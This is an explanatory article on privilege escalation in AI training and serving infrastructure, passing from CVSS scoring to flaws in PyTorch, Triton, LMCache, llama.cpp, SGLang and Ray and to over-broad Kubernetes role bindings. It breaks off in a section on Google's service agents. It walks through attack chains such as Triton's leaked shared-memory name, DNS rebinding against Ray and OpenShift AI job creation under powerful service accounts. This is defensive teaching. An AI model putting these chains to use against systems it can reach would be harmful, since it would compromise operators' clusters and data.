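# Privilege escalation through AI frameworks, access control and GPU drivers

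## Privileges on a machine that trains or serves AI models

Privilege escalation means gaining permissions beyond those an administrator granted. It has been a problem for as long as people have shared computers, because each user's files have to be protected from other users. Machines that train or serve AI models are shared computers too. They contain GPUs (graphics processors, which do most of the arithmetic in modern AI) and run code written by many people. They also hold a model's weights in memory. These are the numbers that training produces, and they can be very expensive to obtain.

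### The layers

The innermost layer is the framework process, a running program built on software such as PyTorch, which supplies the routines for training and running models. In *Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services*, Watson, Kawafi and colleagues (2026) describe serving language models on Isambard-AI, the UK's national AI research supercomputer. Their framework layer consists of vLLM, which generates text from a model, and Ray, which spreads the work over several machines.

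The process runs inside a container, an isolated group of processes that shares the host machine's kernel. The kernel is the core of the operating system and manages memory, files and devices. Root, the account with full control of the operating system, can load code into the kernel. A GPU needs a driver, and part of it, the kernel driver, runs with the kernel's full permissions.

*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how GPU privileges work on NVIDIA hardware. A user's GPU code has the lowest privilege and can access only the memory that the driver has mapped for it. The driver writes these maps, known as page tables, and a small processor on the card runs trusted firmware that manages the device. The paper defines anyone who can access arbitrary GPU memory or issue control commands to the card as privileged on the GPU, whatever their operating system account.

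In a cloud, the kernel usually runs inside a virtual machine, called a guest. A hypervisor creates the guests and keeps them apart, and the host is the physical machine and the system software that controls it. Not every site has a hypervisor. Isambard-AI runs Kubernetes on bare metal, so anyone who took over the kernel there would already control the host.

Identities apply at every layer of the stack. Kubernetes, which many clusters use to start containers and place them on machines, checks each request against a set of roles. A role lists permitted actions, and a role binding grants those permissions to a user or group. Software can have its own identity, called a service account, and a running job can often obtain that account's credentials. Cloud providers have a similar system for storage and virtual machines. An attacker who obtains a credential from one framework process may therefore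 gain permissions on hundreds of machines without breaking out of a container.

Each row below assumes that an attacker fully controls the layer in question.

| Layer | Can read | Can change | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework process | The model, data and credentials open to its account | Its own outputs and any files it may write | Its own job |
| Container | All processes and attached storage inside it | The same, where the storage is writable | Everything inside it |
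| Kernel and its drivers | Every container on the machine, and GPU memory | The same, plus the access rules themselves | Any process, or the machine |
| Guest | All memory and disks of one virtual machine | The same, including its kernel | Itself |
| Hypervisor | Every ordinary guest on the host | The same, plus each guest's devices | Any guest |
| Cluster or cloud identity | Whatever its roles cover, on any machine | Jobs, stored data and sometimes other people's roles | Any job its roles cover |

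### What counts as escalation

MITRE, the US non-profit behind a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, defines privilege escalation as the techniques that adversaries use to gain higher-level permissions on a system or network. MITRE's *Privilege Escalation* lists examples ranging from root to a user account that can reach one specific system or perform one specific function. A researcher who takes over an account that can read a colleague's training data has therefore escalated privileges, even without root access.

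Initial access, the step in which an outsider first gets into a system, is separate from privilege escalation. According to MITRE's *Exploitation for Privilege Escalation*, a new intruder may start in a process with few permissions and then need another flaw to gain more, usually in the operating system or in other software that runs with higher permissions. If the service that an outsider breaks into already runs as root, a single flaw can provide both access and root privileges. On an AI cluster, many potential attackers can skip initial access because they already have an account.

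The remedy depends on the cause. A coding bug is a mistake in a program, such as a driver that fails to check the length of a request and overwrites memory it shouldn't. The vendor fixes it with a patch. When the cause is a wrong permission, every program works as its author intended, but a rule grants too much access and somebody has to change it.

A confused deputy, a privileged program that someone with fewer rights tricks into acting for them, is harder to spot. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler there had permission to write files in its system directory so that it could record usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the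 operating system let it overwrite the company's billing records.

The problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its licence, and had no way to specify which one it was using. Hardy could not blame the code, which had been correct until someone added the licence. Checking file names would not have helped much, since the directory held other sensitive files and some users might have had good reason to write there. Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. The user would have had to supply a capability for the billing file, but did not have one.

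Clusters run many privileged programs that act on users' behalf. On Isambard-AI, a user adds a note to a job's description to request a private channel on the high-speed network, and a privileged plugin then configures the network card. Watson and colleagues adopted a design that ties each grant to the container's network namespace, an identifier that the container's occupant cannot alter from inside, because user and group numbers alone would not have given that assurance.

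The principle of least privilege applies whatever the cause of an escalation. Every program and user should hold only the permissions their job requires. This limits what an attacker gains from a bug, though it does not prevent bugs. Google Cloud's *Best practices for GKE RBAC*, guidance for Google's managed Kubernetes service, recommends the principle for this reason. It also identifies the permission to bind roles as a common risk, because whoever holds it may be able to grant further permissions. Following the principle is laborious. For example, the last time Hardy wrote down Tymshare's conditions for a program to open a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

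### Why AI systems are exposed

An AI cluster exists to run code that its users bring, while an ordinary web service mostly runs code that its owner chose. The cluster therefore lets its users run their own programs on the machine, an ability that an attacker would normally have to work to get.

A training job also has to pass work to a GPU at full speed, and often to a fast network card, so administrators give containers access to these devices. That access exposes large, privileged drivers to the containers. Watson and colleagues faced this problem with Isambard-AI's network, whose direct memory transfers bypass the kernel's networking code and are not subject to Kubernetes network policies. Without modification, all containers on the same machine would have shared the host's network devices, with nothing separating the tenants' traffic.

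A training job reads large datasets and writes checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model. The easiest way to stop such jobs from failing is to give their service account access to an entire storage area. *Enabling Adversarial Robustness in AI Models through Kubeflow MLOps* (2026), a paper on Kubeflow, an open-source platform for building and running models on Kubernetes, links misconfiguration to privilege escalation, unauthorised access to cluster resources and movement from one part of the cluster to another. The model's weights are in GPU memory while it runs, and Lin and colleagues leaked a language model's weights from there.

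Training and deployment differ in who can reach the machine and what an attacker can damage. Training usually runs as a batch job. A scheduler assigns the machines, and the job runs its owner's code with wide access to data until it finishes. The most likely attacker already has an account. An interruption loses the work done since the last checkpoint, but an unnoticed change to the data or weights carries over into every later copy of the model.

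Watson and colleagues put each shared model behind a single network endpoint, so that users can send requests instead of code, and they count strong sandboxing among the advantages. The sandboxing holds only as long as the serving software handles requests purely as data. The serving process runs continuously with the weights in memory, is exposed to far more people than a training job is, and receives everything its users type. If it stops, all of them lose access at once.

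### Where an attacker starts

A stranger on the network has no account and can only send traffic to whatever the cluster exposes. A data scientist with a notebook, a web page for writing and running code piece by piece, starts with far more access because their account is meant for running code and the notebook often has its own service account.

A co-tenant is someone whose jobs share a GPU with the victim's. The jobs may take turns on the GPU or run at the same time through NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service, which Lin and colleagues describe in clusters that share a GPU among containers. In both cases, the driver and the GPU's memory hardware have to keep the co-tenant's code from accessing the victim's data.

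An attacker can publish a malicious model file and wait for someone to load it, without ever connecting to the machine. If loading the file can run code, that code runs with the victim's permissions. An insider on the host, such as a cloud provider's administrator, starts with more privilege than any layer the customer controls. Only a confidential VM, whose memory the processor encrypts and protects from the host, is designed to keep such an insider out.

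### How to read a CVE entry

A CVE identifier is the public name of one flaw, made up of a year and a serial number. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. FIRST, a US non-profit that supports security response teams, owns and manages the system. *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the US standards agency NIST, lists scores up to 3.9 as Low, 4.0 to 6.9 as Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as High, and 9.0 or more as Critical.

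Red Hat's *CVE-2025-10725* is a good entry to practise on. It describes a flaw in OpenShift AI, the company's platform for AI work, that could let a data scientist with an ordinary notebook account become administrator of the whole cluster. Its severity score of 9.9 is calculated from a vector, a string of abbreviations separated by slashes. Red Hat's vector begins "CVSS:3.1/AV:N/AC:L", where 3.1 is the version of the scoring system, and continues in the same format through the parts below.

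| Part | Metric and value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| AV:N | Attack vector: network | The attacker can work from a distance |
| AC:L | Attack complexity: low | The attack works repeatedly, without special conditions |
| PR:L | Privileges required: low | The attacker needs an ordinary user's permissions |
| UI:N | User interaction: none | Nobody else has to open or click anything |
| S:C | Scope: changed | The harm reaches beyond the flawed component's own area of control |
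| C:H, I:H, A:H | Confidentiality, integrity, availability: high | The attacker can read, alter and shut down what they reach |

"Privileges required" describes the privileges an attacker must hold before the attack, not those they hold afterwards. None means the attacker needs no account, and High means they need something like administrative control. The author of a malicious file is usually rated None, with user interaction marked as required.

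"Scope" depends on security authorities, FIRST's term for mechanisms, such as applications, operating systems and sandboxes, that define and enforce who may use which resources. Scope changes when a flaw in a component under one authority harms something under another, for example when an attacker moves from a container to its machine or from a guest to its host.

The version 3.1 equations give Red Hat's vector 3.11 for ease of attack and 6.05 for impact, multiply the sum by 1.08 because scope changed, and round up to 9.9, which is Critical. With scope unchanged, the parts are 2.84 and 5.87, there is no multiplier, and the sum rounds up to 8.8, which is High.

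Analysts do not always agree on scope. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VMware as of 07/12/2025* (2025) lists one flaw whose scope was marked as changed by the original supplier of the score. NIST marked it unchanged because it found "No identification of security boundaries being crossed." Version 4.0 of FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) drops the scope metric and rates the impact on the vulnerable system separately from the impact on other systems.

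The text accompanying a severity score matters as much as the score. Red Hat rates its 9.9 flaw Important rather than Critical because the attacker needs to log in. For users who cannot upgrade immediately, it proposes changing a role binding, which strongly suggests that a wrong permission caused the flaw. The base score assumes a reasonable worst case, and FIRST advises users to adjust it for their own environment.

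Second opinions on a CVE's score are becoming rarer. Because of the growing number of CVEs, NIST (2026) announced in April that its National Vulnerability Database would no longer analyse every one in detail, or routinely add its own score where the submitter had supplied one. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that by mid-November one count for the year had passed 100,000 and another stood at 97,664, up from 48,150 on the second count for all of 2025. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4 percent, so a high score is weak evidence that anyone is using the flaw.

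### A climb through the layers

In a hypothetical case, a data scientist works in a notebook on a GPU cluster that their company rents from a cloud provider, and wants the weights of a model that belongs to another customer on the same host.

A data scientist's notebook runs in a container under an ordinary account. The company's model server runs in a different container and controls access by checking who may send it commands. A coding bug in that check lets the data scientist run code inside the server, read the company's own model and colleagues' prompts, and obtain the server's service account credentials.

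A role binding determines what those credentials allow. To save time, somebody once gave the account permission to start jobs anywhere in the company's cluster. If an administrator had only let it fetch one model from storage, this route would have ended here. The data scientist uses the broader permission to start a container on a machine that shares a host with the other customer.

The next barrier is the container boundary, which the kernel enforces with help from the tools that connect containers to GPUs. A flaw in those tools allows a container escape, which is access from inside the container to the machine that runs it. The data scientist uses the escape to become root in the guest. If the service account could also start containers with root's permissions on the machine, this step would not require a flaw. As root, the data scientist can access everything the company keeps in that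 guest, but not the other customer's guest.

The hypervisor and the IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of host memory a device may read or write, separate the two guests. A flaw in the software that divides the physical GPU among guests lets the data scientist reach the host, where they can read the other customer's weights unless that customer runs a confidential VM.

Three of these four steps rely on product flaws that could each receive a CVE entry. The loose role binding would not receive one, because it is one company's configuration, not a product defect. The severity scores would also understate the full escalation, since each rates one flaw by itself. If an analyst decided that the hypervisor flaw required high privileges, because only root in a guest could use it, the score for an otherwise severe local flaw would fall from 8.8 to 8.2, even though the data scientist already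 has root by that step.

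## Framework flaws that let an attacker run code

In the hypothetical escalation, the data scientist first gained privileges through a coding bug in a model server. Such bugs often allow remote code execution, in which attackers make a program on another machine run their chosen instructions. The instructions run with the permissions of the process that received them, so the attacker can open whatever that process can. The attacker also gets root access if the operator started the server as root, and cloud credentials if the operator left them where the server can read them, but this extra access comes from the operator's choices rather than the bug.

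### Model files that contain instructions

Python programs commonly save objects in a format called pickle. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object. An instruction can call a function named in the file, using arguments also stored there. Python needs this because it can recreate some objects only by running the code that made them. An attacker can write a file that names a different function, such as one that starts another program. Python calls the function while it is still reading the file, so inspecting the finished object doesn't prevent the call.

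PyTorch has traditionally saved models as pickles, so a researcher who loads a downloaded model may be running a stranger's code. To make this safer, PyTorch's developers gave the loading function, torch.load, a restricted mode that users turn on with the weights_only option. According to BeyondMachines' *Critical remote code execution flaw reported in PyTorch Framework*, the mode was supposed to accept only basic types, such as lists, dictionaries and tensors, the arrays of numbers that hold a model's weights.

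Docker's *CVE-2025-32434* reproduces a report by the researcher Ji'an Zhou, who found that a malicious file could still run code with PyTorch's restricted mode switched on. Zhou pointed out that PyTorch's documentation treated this mode as safe, so the flaw also endangered users who knew about pickle's risks and had taken the recommended precaution. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a database of open-source flaws, lists version 2.5.1 and earlier as vulnerable. Version 2.6.0 contains the fix.

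The same entry gives the flaw a score of 9.3 under CVSS version 4.0, which assumes that an attack needs no user interaction. That assumption fits a service that automatically loads whatever its users upload. The score is probably too high for a researcher who opens a downloaded model by hand, because opening it is user interaction. Docker also lists a forecast from EPSS, which put the chance of attackers using the flaw in the next 30 days at about 0.2 percent.

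On a training cluster, someone who already has an account can also use a malicious file to gain more access. ZenML is software for building training pipelines, in which each step saves its output to a shared store and later steps load it. *CVE-2026-68772* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes how someone with write access to the store could replace a saved pickle with a malicious one. Its code would then run under the account of the next user or pipeline to load it. Someone allowed only to write files could therefore act as a colleague, or as an automated job with far more access than either of them.

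The more reliable remedy is a file format that contains no instructions. Safetensors, which the model-hosting company Hugging Face developed, consists of a header with the name, type and shape of each tensor, followed by the numbers themselves. A single oversight in the operations that a restricted pickle loader permits is enough to defeat it, and safetensors avoids this risk because its reader has no operations to permit. However, the format cannot hold arbitrary Python objects. A downloaded model can also still be unsafe, because the reader could have a memory error and the model's author may supply Python code alongside the weights.

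### Internal sockets without a login

Pickle is more dangerous over a network connection than in a file, because the attacker does not have to wait for anyone to open it. Serving a large model usually takes several processes, which exchange messages through sockets, the endpoints of a connection. Many frameworks use the ZeroMQ library for this.

In 2024, Oligo Security, which sells attack-detection software, examined Meta's Llama Stack and found a ZeroMQ socket that unpickled every message it received. The socket had no authentication, so anyone who could connect could run code. The researchers then found nearly identical code in NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, in vLLM and a similar server called SGLang, and in Modular's Max Server. Developers had copied files from one project to another, and SGLang's vulnerable file began with the comment "Adapted from vLLM". Oligo named the pattern ShadowMQ.

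Meta replaced pickle with JSON and Modular replaced it with MessagePack, formats that can carry only data. NVIDIA made the receiver check an HMAC, a code that only someone with the shared key can compute, so this protection works only while the key stays secret. The vLLM developers moved users to a newer engine without the flaw. When Oligo published its findings, Microsoft's research framework Sarathi-Serve had no fix and SGLang's fixes were incomplete.

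Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets exposed to the internet. That count is a poor measure of how many servers were vulnerable, since ZeroMQ itself is harmless and many of those sockets may never have used pickle. The evidence for the copying is much stronger, because anyone can compare the files.

Even after the problem was publicized, CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of flaws, reported more pickle flaws in SGLang in March 2026, including one in the socket for its image and video features and another in a script for replaying recorded requests. SGLang's developers fixed them in version 0.5.10, and CERT/CC recommended that maintainers avoid pickle altogether. In July, CERT/CC reported another pickle flaw, this time in SGLang's backup system for models that it splits across GPUs. There was no patch at the time, so CERT/CC advised keeping the socket off untrusted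 networks and turning off the setting that selects pickle for internal messages.

VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* describes a flaw in another model server. The server's developers had added a check that each message was of the expected type, but it ran after the message was unpickled, when any malicious code in it would already have run. Versions before 0.16.0 have the flaw.

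The developers of LMCache also placed a check too late. LMCache stores a language model's earlier computations on text so that servers such as vLLM do not have to repeat them. In its multiprocess mode, the cache runs as a separate server, and the model's worker processes connect to it through ZeroMQ. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reports the security company JFrog's finding that the socket had no authentication and that the server unpickled part of a message before checking the message's type. An attacker could therefore run code by sending a single message. The flaw, CVE-2026-105192, had been in LMCache since version 0.3.9, released a year earlier.

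Settings determined who could send that message. By default, the server accepts connections only from its own machine, and a copy of LMCache running inside a single vLLM process does not open the socket at all. To share a cache between several machines, an operator has to open the server to the network, and LMCache's own Kubernetes example opened it on every network interface. JFrog's score of 9.8 applies to a server that other machines can reach.

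LMCache's developers fixed it in version 0.5.6, which was out by 16 October, nine days after JFrog's disclosure. OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) lists the changes, which include replacing pickle with a form of MessagePack that accepts only a fixed list of types. The developers also made the example deployments accept only local connections and stopped running the official containers as root.

That last change would not have prevented the attack. Running as root was a separate decision that made the attack worse, because it let the intruder alter anything in the container and gave them more ways to attempt a container escape. An attacker would also need to escape the container to achieve the "full system compromise" that OffSeq warns of, so the flaw's CVSS vector leaves the scope unchanged.

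The new version may still have flaws. The day before JFrog's disclosure, a GitHub user filed six more reports, including a claim that outsiders could read different tenants' cached data without logging in. LMCache's maintainers had not confirmed any of the six as of 7 October, according to The Hacker News.

### Memory errors in Triton and llama.cpp

Much of the fast code in AI frameworks is written in C and C++, which rely on the programmer to keep each read and write inside the right piece of memory. If a check is missing, an attacker may be able to overwrite data the program depends on, sometimes including the values that determine which code runs next.

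NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server runs models from many frameworks and has a component, called a backend, for each. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes a chain of flaws in the Python backend that Wiz reported to NVIDIA in May 2025. The part of this backend written in C++ receives requests, and a separate process loads and runs the model. The two exchange data through shared memory, a region that both can read and write and that they locate by name. The name includes a long random identifier, and the region's security depended on keeping the name private.

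1. The attacker, who needs no account, sends a very large request. The backend fails to enlarge its shared memory and returns an error message that includes the region's full name.
2. Triton allows its clients to register shared memory of their own, which saves sending large inputs and outputs over the network. The attacker registers the leaked name. Triton accepts it without checking whether the region belongs to a client or to the backend.
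3. The attacker sends ordinary requests that give this region as the place for inputs or outputs. Triton then reads from and writes to the backend's private memory for them.
4. That memory contains pointers, which are values that give the location of other data, and a queue of internal messages. By altering these, the attacker can reach memory outside the region and work towards control of the server. Wiz did not publish the details of this step.

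In the second step, Triton becomes a confused deputy, much like Hardy's compiler, because it uses its own permission to access a region that the client has only named. The leaked name would have been useless if Triton had required proof that the client owned the region.

NVIDIA fixed the chain (CVE-2025-23319, CVE-2025-23320 and CVE-2025-23334) in version 25.07 on 4 August 2025. Even without root, an attacker who completed the chain could copy the models, read users' data and change the answers users received.

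Two other Triton flaws from the same summer received scores of 9.8, although nobody had shown that they could do more than crash the server. *Uncovering memory corruption in NVIDIA Triton (as a new hire)*, by an engineer at the security company Trail of Bits, explains that Triton reserved memory in proportion to the number of pieces in which a request arrived. A request split into a huge number of tiny pieces exhausted the stack, a small, fixed area of memory. The engineer tried to turn the crash into code execution and failed, but considered it realistic given Wiz's work. At least one of the bugs was more than five years old. NVIDIA's fix, also in 25.07, moved the data to a larger area of memory and added a safe exit for when that area runs out. Authentication on most of the affected routes was optional and off by default.

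Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Triton Inference Server IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution* (2025) describes a flaw from the hacking contest Pwn2Own. The flaw lets an attacker write past the end of a buffer in Triton's internal messaging and, when combined with other flaws, run code as root. The server was presumably already running as root, so an attacker who took it over would have inherited its permissions rather than gained root from the memory error itself.

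The llama.cpp flaw of November 2026 is similar. People use llama.cpp to run language models on their own computers, and its optional RPC server, which has no authentication, lets one machine pass part of the work to another. Faisal (2026), in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*, explains that the server normally checks whether a copy fits inside its destination. If the destination was a tensor with no elements, the server skipped the check and wrote the data to memory outside the destination. An attacker could also learn where the server kept its buffers, and so could choose which memory to overwrite.

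The flaw, CVE-2026-137567, has a severity score of 9.8. It became public on 26 November, two days after build b12658 fixed it. People who run llama.cpp on a single machine and have never started the RPC server were not exposed. The developers had already described the server as "fragile and insecure" and told people to keep it off open networks. The warning was justified, since according to Faisal this was the server's third critical flaw in about five weeks. But it doesn't protect operators who haven't read it, and a company's internal network can extend further than its operators realise.

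### A filter that Python runs as code

SGLang's latest flaw is in a debugging tool that records data from inside a running model, and it involves neither pickle nor a memory error. Users can control the tool by sending it a filter, which SGLang evaluated as a Python expression. The developers tried to sandbox these expressions by restricting what they could use, but a Python function carries a reference to the contents of the module it came from. An attacker could start from a permitted function and follow that reference out of the sandbox.

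OffSeq's *CVE-2026-111391* (2026) lists versions 0.5.10 to 0.5.22 as vulnerable, so the release that fixed the March pickle flaws was also the first to have this one. The tool requires no login. It is reachable only if an operator has assigned it a network port, and it should have no port on a production server. The attacker's code runs in the scheduler process the next time the model runs.

The entry, dated 16 October, has a score of 9.2 and lists no fixed version, so the immediate protection is to leave the debugging port unset. A lasting fix would probably replace Python's handling of the text with a small parser, so that an attacker's input never runs as code. The parser would have to support little more than names and comparisons, which are nearly all a filter needs.

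### Ray's open job interface

People use Ray for both training and serving models. Users submit programs through a job interface, and Ray runs them across the cluster. For most of Ray's history this interface had no authentication, so anyone who could reach it over the network could run code on the cluster without exploiting a bug.

Ray's maker said this was by design. According to Ray's documentation, "Security and isolation must be enforced outside of the Ray Cluster", and Ray should run only trusted code in a safe network. This argument has some merit, because Ray exists to run its users' programs and cannot distinguish harmful programs from useful ones, and many companies already have gateways that check who is connecting. But it depends on operators building that protection. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* describes Ray as the kind of system that data science teams set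 up quickly and security staff then forget.

Attackers exploited this in a campaign that Oligo Security called ShadowRay. The Next Web reports that they scanned more than 230,000 servers open to the internet. They took over some of these, where they mined cryptocurrency and stole credentials, source code and models. The campaign is firm evidence that many operators lacked the safe network that Ray's design assumed.

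A malicious website can reach Ray on a developer's laptop, even though only programs on the laptop can connect to it. The developer's web browser is one of those programs, and it runs code from every site the developer visits. Browsers normally stop a page on one site from using another site's data, but a technique called DNS rebinding gets around this rule. The attacker's domain name first points to the attacker's server and then, once the page has loaded, to the developer's own machine. Because the name has not changed, the browser treats Ray as part of the attacker's site.

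To block attacks from browsers, Ray refused any request whose User-Agent header, the text that identifies the browser, began with "Mozilla", as browsers' headers usually do. GitLab's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025) explains that this failed because the web standard allows a page to change the header, and in Firefox and Safari a malicious page could do so and send Ray a job. A developer running Ray only had to visit the page, or see a malicious advertisement on a legitimate one. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026) adds that the attack could also reach Ray on nearby machines. A private network offers little protection against this because the browser is already inside it.

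GitLab blames the "longstanding decision" not to authenticate important parts of Ray, and gives the flaw a score of 9.6. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62593* rates it Important instead of Critical, because the attacker needs both a visit from the developer and a successful DNS rebinding. These requirements do make an attack harder, but attackers have still exploited the flaw. On 17 August 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its catalogue of flaws known to be exploited. By then, a fixed version, Ray 2.52.0, had been available for almost nine months. CISA gave federal agencies until 20 August to update Ray or stop using it, one of the shortest deadlines it sets. It did not publish details of the attacks, so their scale is unclear.

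Ray 2.52.0 replaced the header check with what Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, calls proper browser-origin controls. It also introduced Ray's first built-in authentication, a secret token that must accompany each request, but operators had to turn it on themselves. Anyscale recommends the token as a second defence against DNS rebinding because a page from another site can't read or guess it.

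Security researchers and the vendor disagreed about whether that default was itself a flaw. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration*, which credits Jonathan Leitschuh, scored it 9.3, and it received its own CVE identifier. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), the CVE Program withdrew that identifier because the default was not a valid vulnerability under the vendor's security model and because it conflicted with an older entry, CVE-2023-48022.

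Ray's open job interface works as its makers promised, but in the way people run Ray, it lets in anyone who finds it. The dispute is over which of these standards to apply. How people run Ray is the more useful standard for an operator, and a rejected CVE does not mean that a default is safe.

Ray's developers have since moved towards the researchers' view. Under the schedule in Ray's documentation, version 2.59 requires the token by default for clusters on a single machine, and version 2.61 for all clusters. Operators can still opt out, but according to Ray's newer documentation, the cluster then logs a warning that anyone who can reach its ports can run code on it.

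The token can keep strangers out, but it cannot protect data scientists who share a cluster from one another, because the whole cluster uses the same token. The token does not expire, and Ray keeps it in an ordinary text file. On an unencrypted connection, an eavesdropper can copy it. Ray's documentation is also written on the assumption that a developer's machine has a single user or that all its users trust each other.

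### What the process's account adds

The table separates what each flaw gives directly from what an attacker gains only because of the way someone set up the process.

| Flaw | Where it arises | The attacker's code runs as | What can make it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's restricted loader | Training and serving | Whoever loads the file | Cloud credentials in a notebook or pipeline |
| ZenML's shared store | Training | The next user or pipeline to load the file | A pipeline account with wide access |
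| LMCache's socket | Serving | The cache process | Root in the official containers before 0.5.6 |
| Triton's shared memory | Serving | The model server | A server that runs as root |
| llama.cpp's RPC server | Serving across several machines | The RPC server | Root, or credentials on that machine |
| SGLang's debugging filter | Serving | The scheduler process | Root, or credentials open to the scheduler |
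| Ray's job interface and browser flaw | Training, serving and development | The account that runs Ray | Credentials and data across the cluster |

Severity scores mostly leave out the last column. The PyTorch, LMDeploy and SGLang filter flaws are scored under CVSS 4.0, and all three are rated "none" for harm to other systems. The score is the same 9.3 whether the server holds the key to a company's entire storage or nothing of value. FIRST leaves it to users to adjust the score for their own systems. For managed services such as Ray on Vertex AI, that includes finding out which service account the provider has attached to the cluster.

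Ray's flaws are the only ones in the table that attackers are confirmed to have used. Faisal reports no attacks on llama.cpp as of late November, and researchers found the Triton and LMCache flaws by studying the software, not by investigating break-ins. This is only weak evidence that nobody has exploited the flaws outside Ray. JFrog's advisory, for instance, didn't include a way for LMCache's operators to tell whether someone had already attacked their servers.

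The ShadowRay attackers stole credentials as well as computing time. Upgrading the software or closing the job interface does not invalidate a stolen credential, which works until it expires or someone revokes it.

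## Roles and service accounts that grant too much

An attacker who steals a credential can use the permissions granted to its owner. On many AI platforms these are broader than the work requires, sometimes because an administrator was in a hurry or the vendor set overly broad defaults. The attacker can then gain privileges through the platform's ordinary features, without exploiting a memory error or planting a malicious file.

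### Lists, roles and bindings

An access-control list belongs to a single resource, such as a file, and names the users who may read or change it. This makes it easy to check who has access to that resource. But keeping thousands of lists up to date is laborious, because an administrator may have to edit many of them whenever someone joins or leaves a team.

Role-based access control, the system of roles and bindings that Kubernetes uses, lets an administrator define a role once and reuse it. However, an unnecessary permission in a role goes to everyone who holds that role.

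Kubernetes divides a cluster into namespaces, which keep different teams' jobs and settings apart. A role binding grants permissions within one namespace, while a cluster role binding grants them in every namespace, including those that contain the cluster's management software. The built-in group system:authenticated includes all users and service accounts that have proved their identity, so a cluster role binding to this group gives all of them its permissions in every namespace. An administrator can't cancel those permissions with a stricter role, because Kubernetes roles can only add permissions.

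Google Cloud groups a customer's resources into projects, and a role granted on a project covers everything inside it. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM* recommends that customers define their own roles, because the ready-made ones "often contain more permissions than you need".

### How a job gets its credentials

A training job usually runs while its owner is away, so it uses a service account. In Kubernetes, the person who starts a job can name any service account in the job's namespace. Kubernetes then places a token for that account, which works much like a temporary password, inside the container without checking whether the person had permission to act as that account. Anyone who can start jobs in a namespace can therefore use the permissions of any service account there, including the most powerful one.

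Cloud providers attach a service account to a virtual machine. Programs on the machine get tokens from a metadata service, which answers requests only from the machine itself. This is safer than storing a permanent password on the disk, because the tokens expire and nobody has to copy them around. However, the metadata service normally doesn't distinguish between a training script and an intruder's program on the same machine, so anyone who can run code there can usually request a token and use the service account's permissions.

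On Google Cloud, roles and scopes both limit what a service account's token can do. The account's roles determine which actions the account may take on which resources, and the token's scopes determine which Google services accept the token. A request must satisfy both, so a narrow scope can block an action that the roles permit, and vice versa.

### OpenShift AI and the right to create jobs

Red Hat's OpenShift is a version of Kubernetes, and OpenShift AI adds notebooks, pipelines and a component called Kueue, which holds batch jobs in a queue until the cluster has room for them. Queue users need permission to create jobs, which OpenShift AI grants through a role. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-10725 openshift-ai* (2025) explains that a cluster role binding gave this role to the system:authenticated group. Every account in the group, including the service accounts of users' notebooks, could therefore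 create jobs in any namespace.

An attacker with a notebook could create a job in a namespace that contains part of the cluster's management software, and set the job to run under a powerful service account there. Kubernetes would accept the request because the binding allows it. The job would run the attacker's code, which could send the account's token back to the notebook. With that token, the attacker could take over still more powerful accounts and eventually become root on the machines that control the cluster.

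The role was reasonable, since data scientists need to submit jobs. The mistake was the combination of who received it and where it applied. If the binding had applied only to each team's own namespace, an attacker could have used only the service accounts there.

The flaw's severity score of 9.9 already reflects that an attacker needs an account. Without that requirement, the score would be the maximum of 10. Red Hat rated the flaw Important instead of Critical because of the requirement. That rating helps a company decide whether strangers could attack it directly, but it is less useful for a shared cluster where hundreds of people have notebooks. The requirement is also easy to meet indirectly. An outsider who runs code in a notebook through a malicious model file can often use the notebook's service account, which was also in the group.

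The Hacker News (2025) reports that the flaw affected versions 2.16, 2.19, 2.21 and 2.22, and that Red Hat changed its advice on 6 October 2025, a week after disclosing the flaw. Red Hat first told customers to remove the binding. It later told those on version 2.19 and above to stop OpenShift AI's management software from controlling the binding, presumably because the software would otherwise restore it. Customers then point the binding at a group that doesn't exist. Red Hat warns them to check the name, because a real group would receive the permissions.

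Customers on version 2.16 can upgrade to 2.16.3, or remove Kueue if they don't use it. The workaround for later versions changes only who holds the role. Administrators can then grant it to the specific people who submit jobs, as Red Hat's original report recommended. This takes more work than a single binding for everyone, which may be why the broad binding existed.

Three Red Hat employees found the flaw. Red Hat received their report on 19 September 2025 and made it public ten days later. An assessment in the CVE record the next day listed no known exploitation. An attack might be hard to recognise afterwards because creating a job is normal on a machine-learning cluster, though the job's namespace and service account would look suspicious.

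### ModeLeak and Google's service agents

Vertex AI is Google's platform for training and running models. Google's newer documentation calls it Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. Vertex AI relies on service agents, which are service accounts that Google creates and manages so that its products can work with a customer's data. Many customers may not know what these accounts can access.

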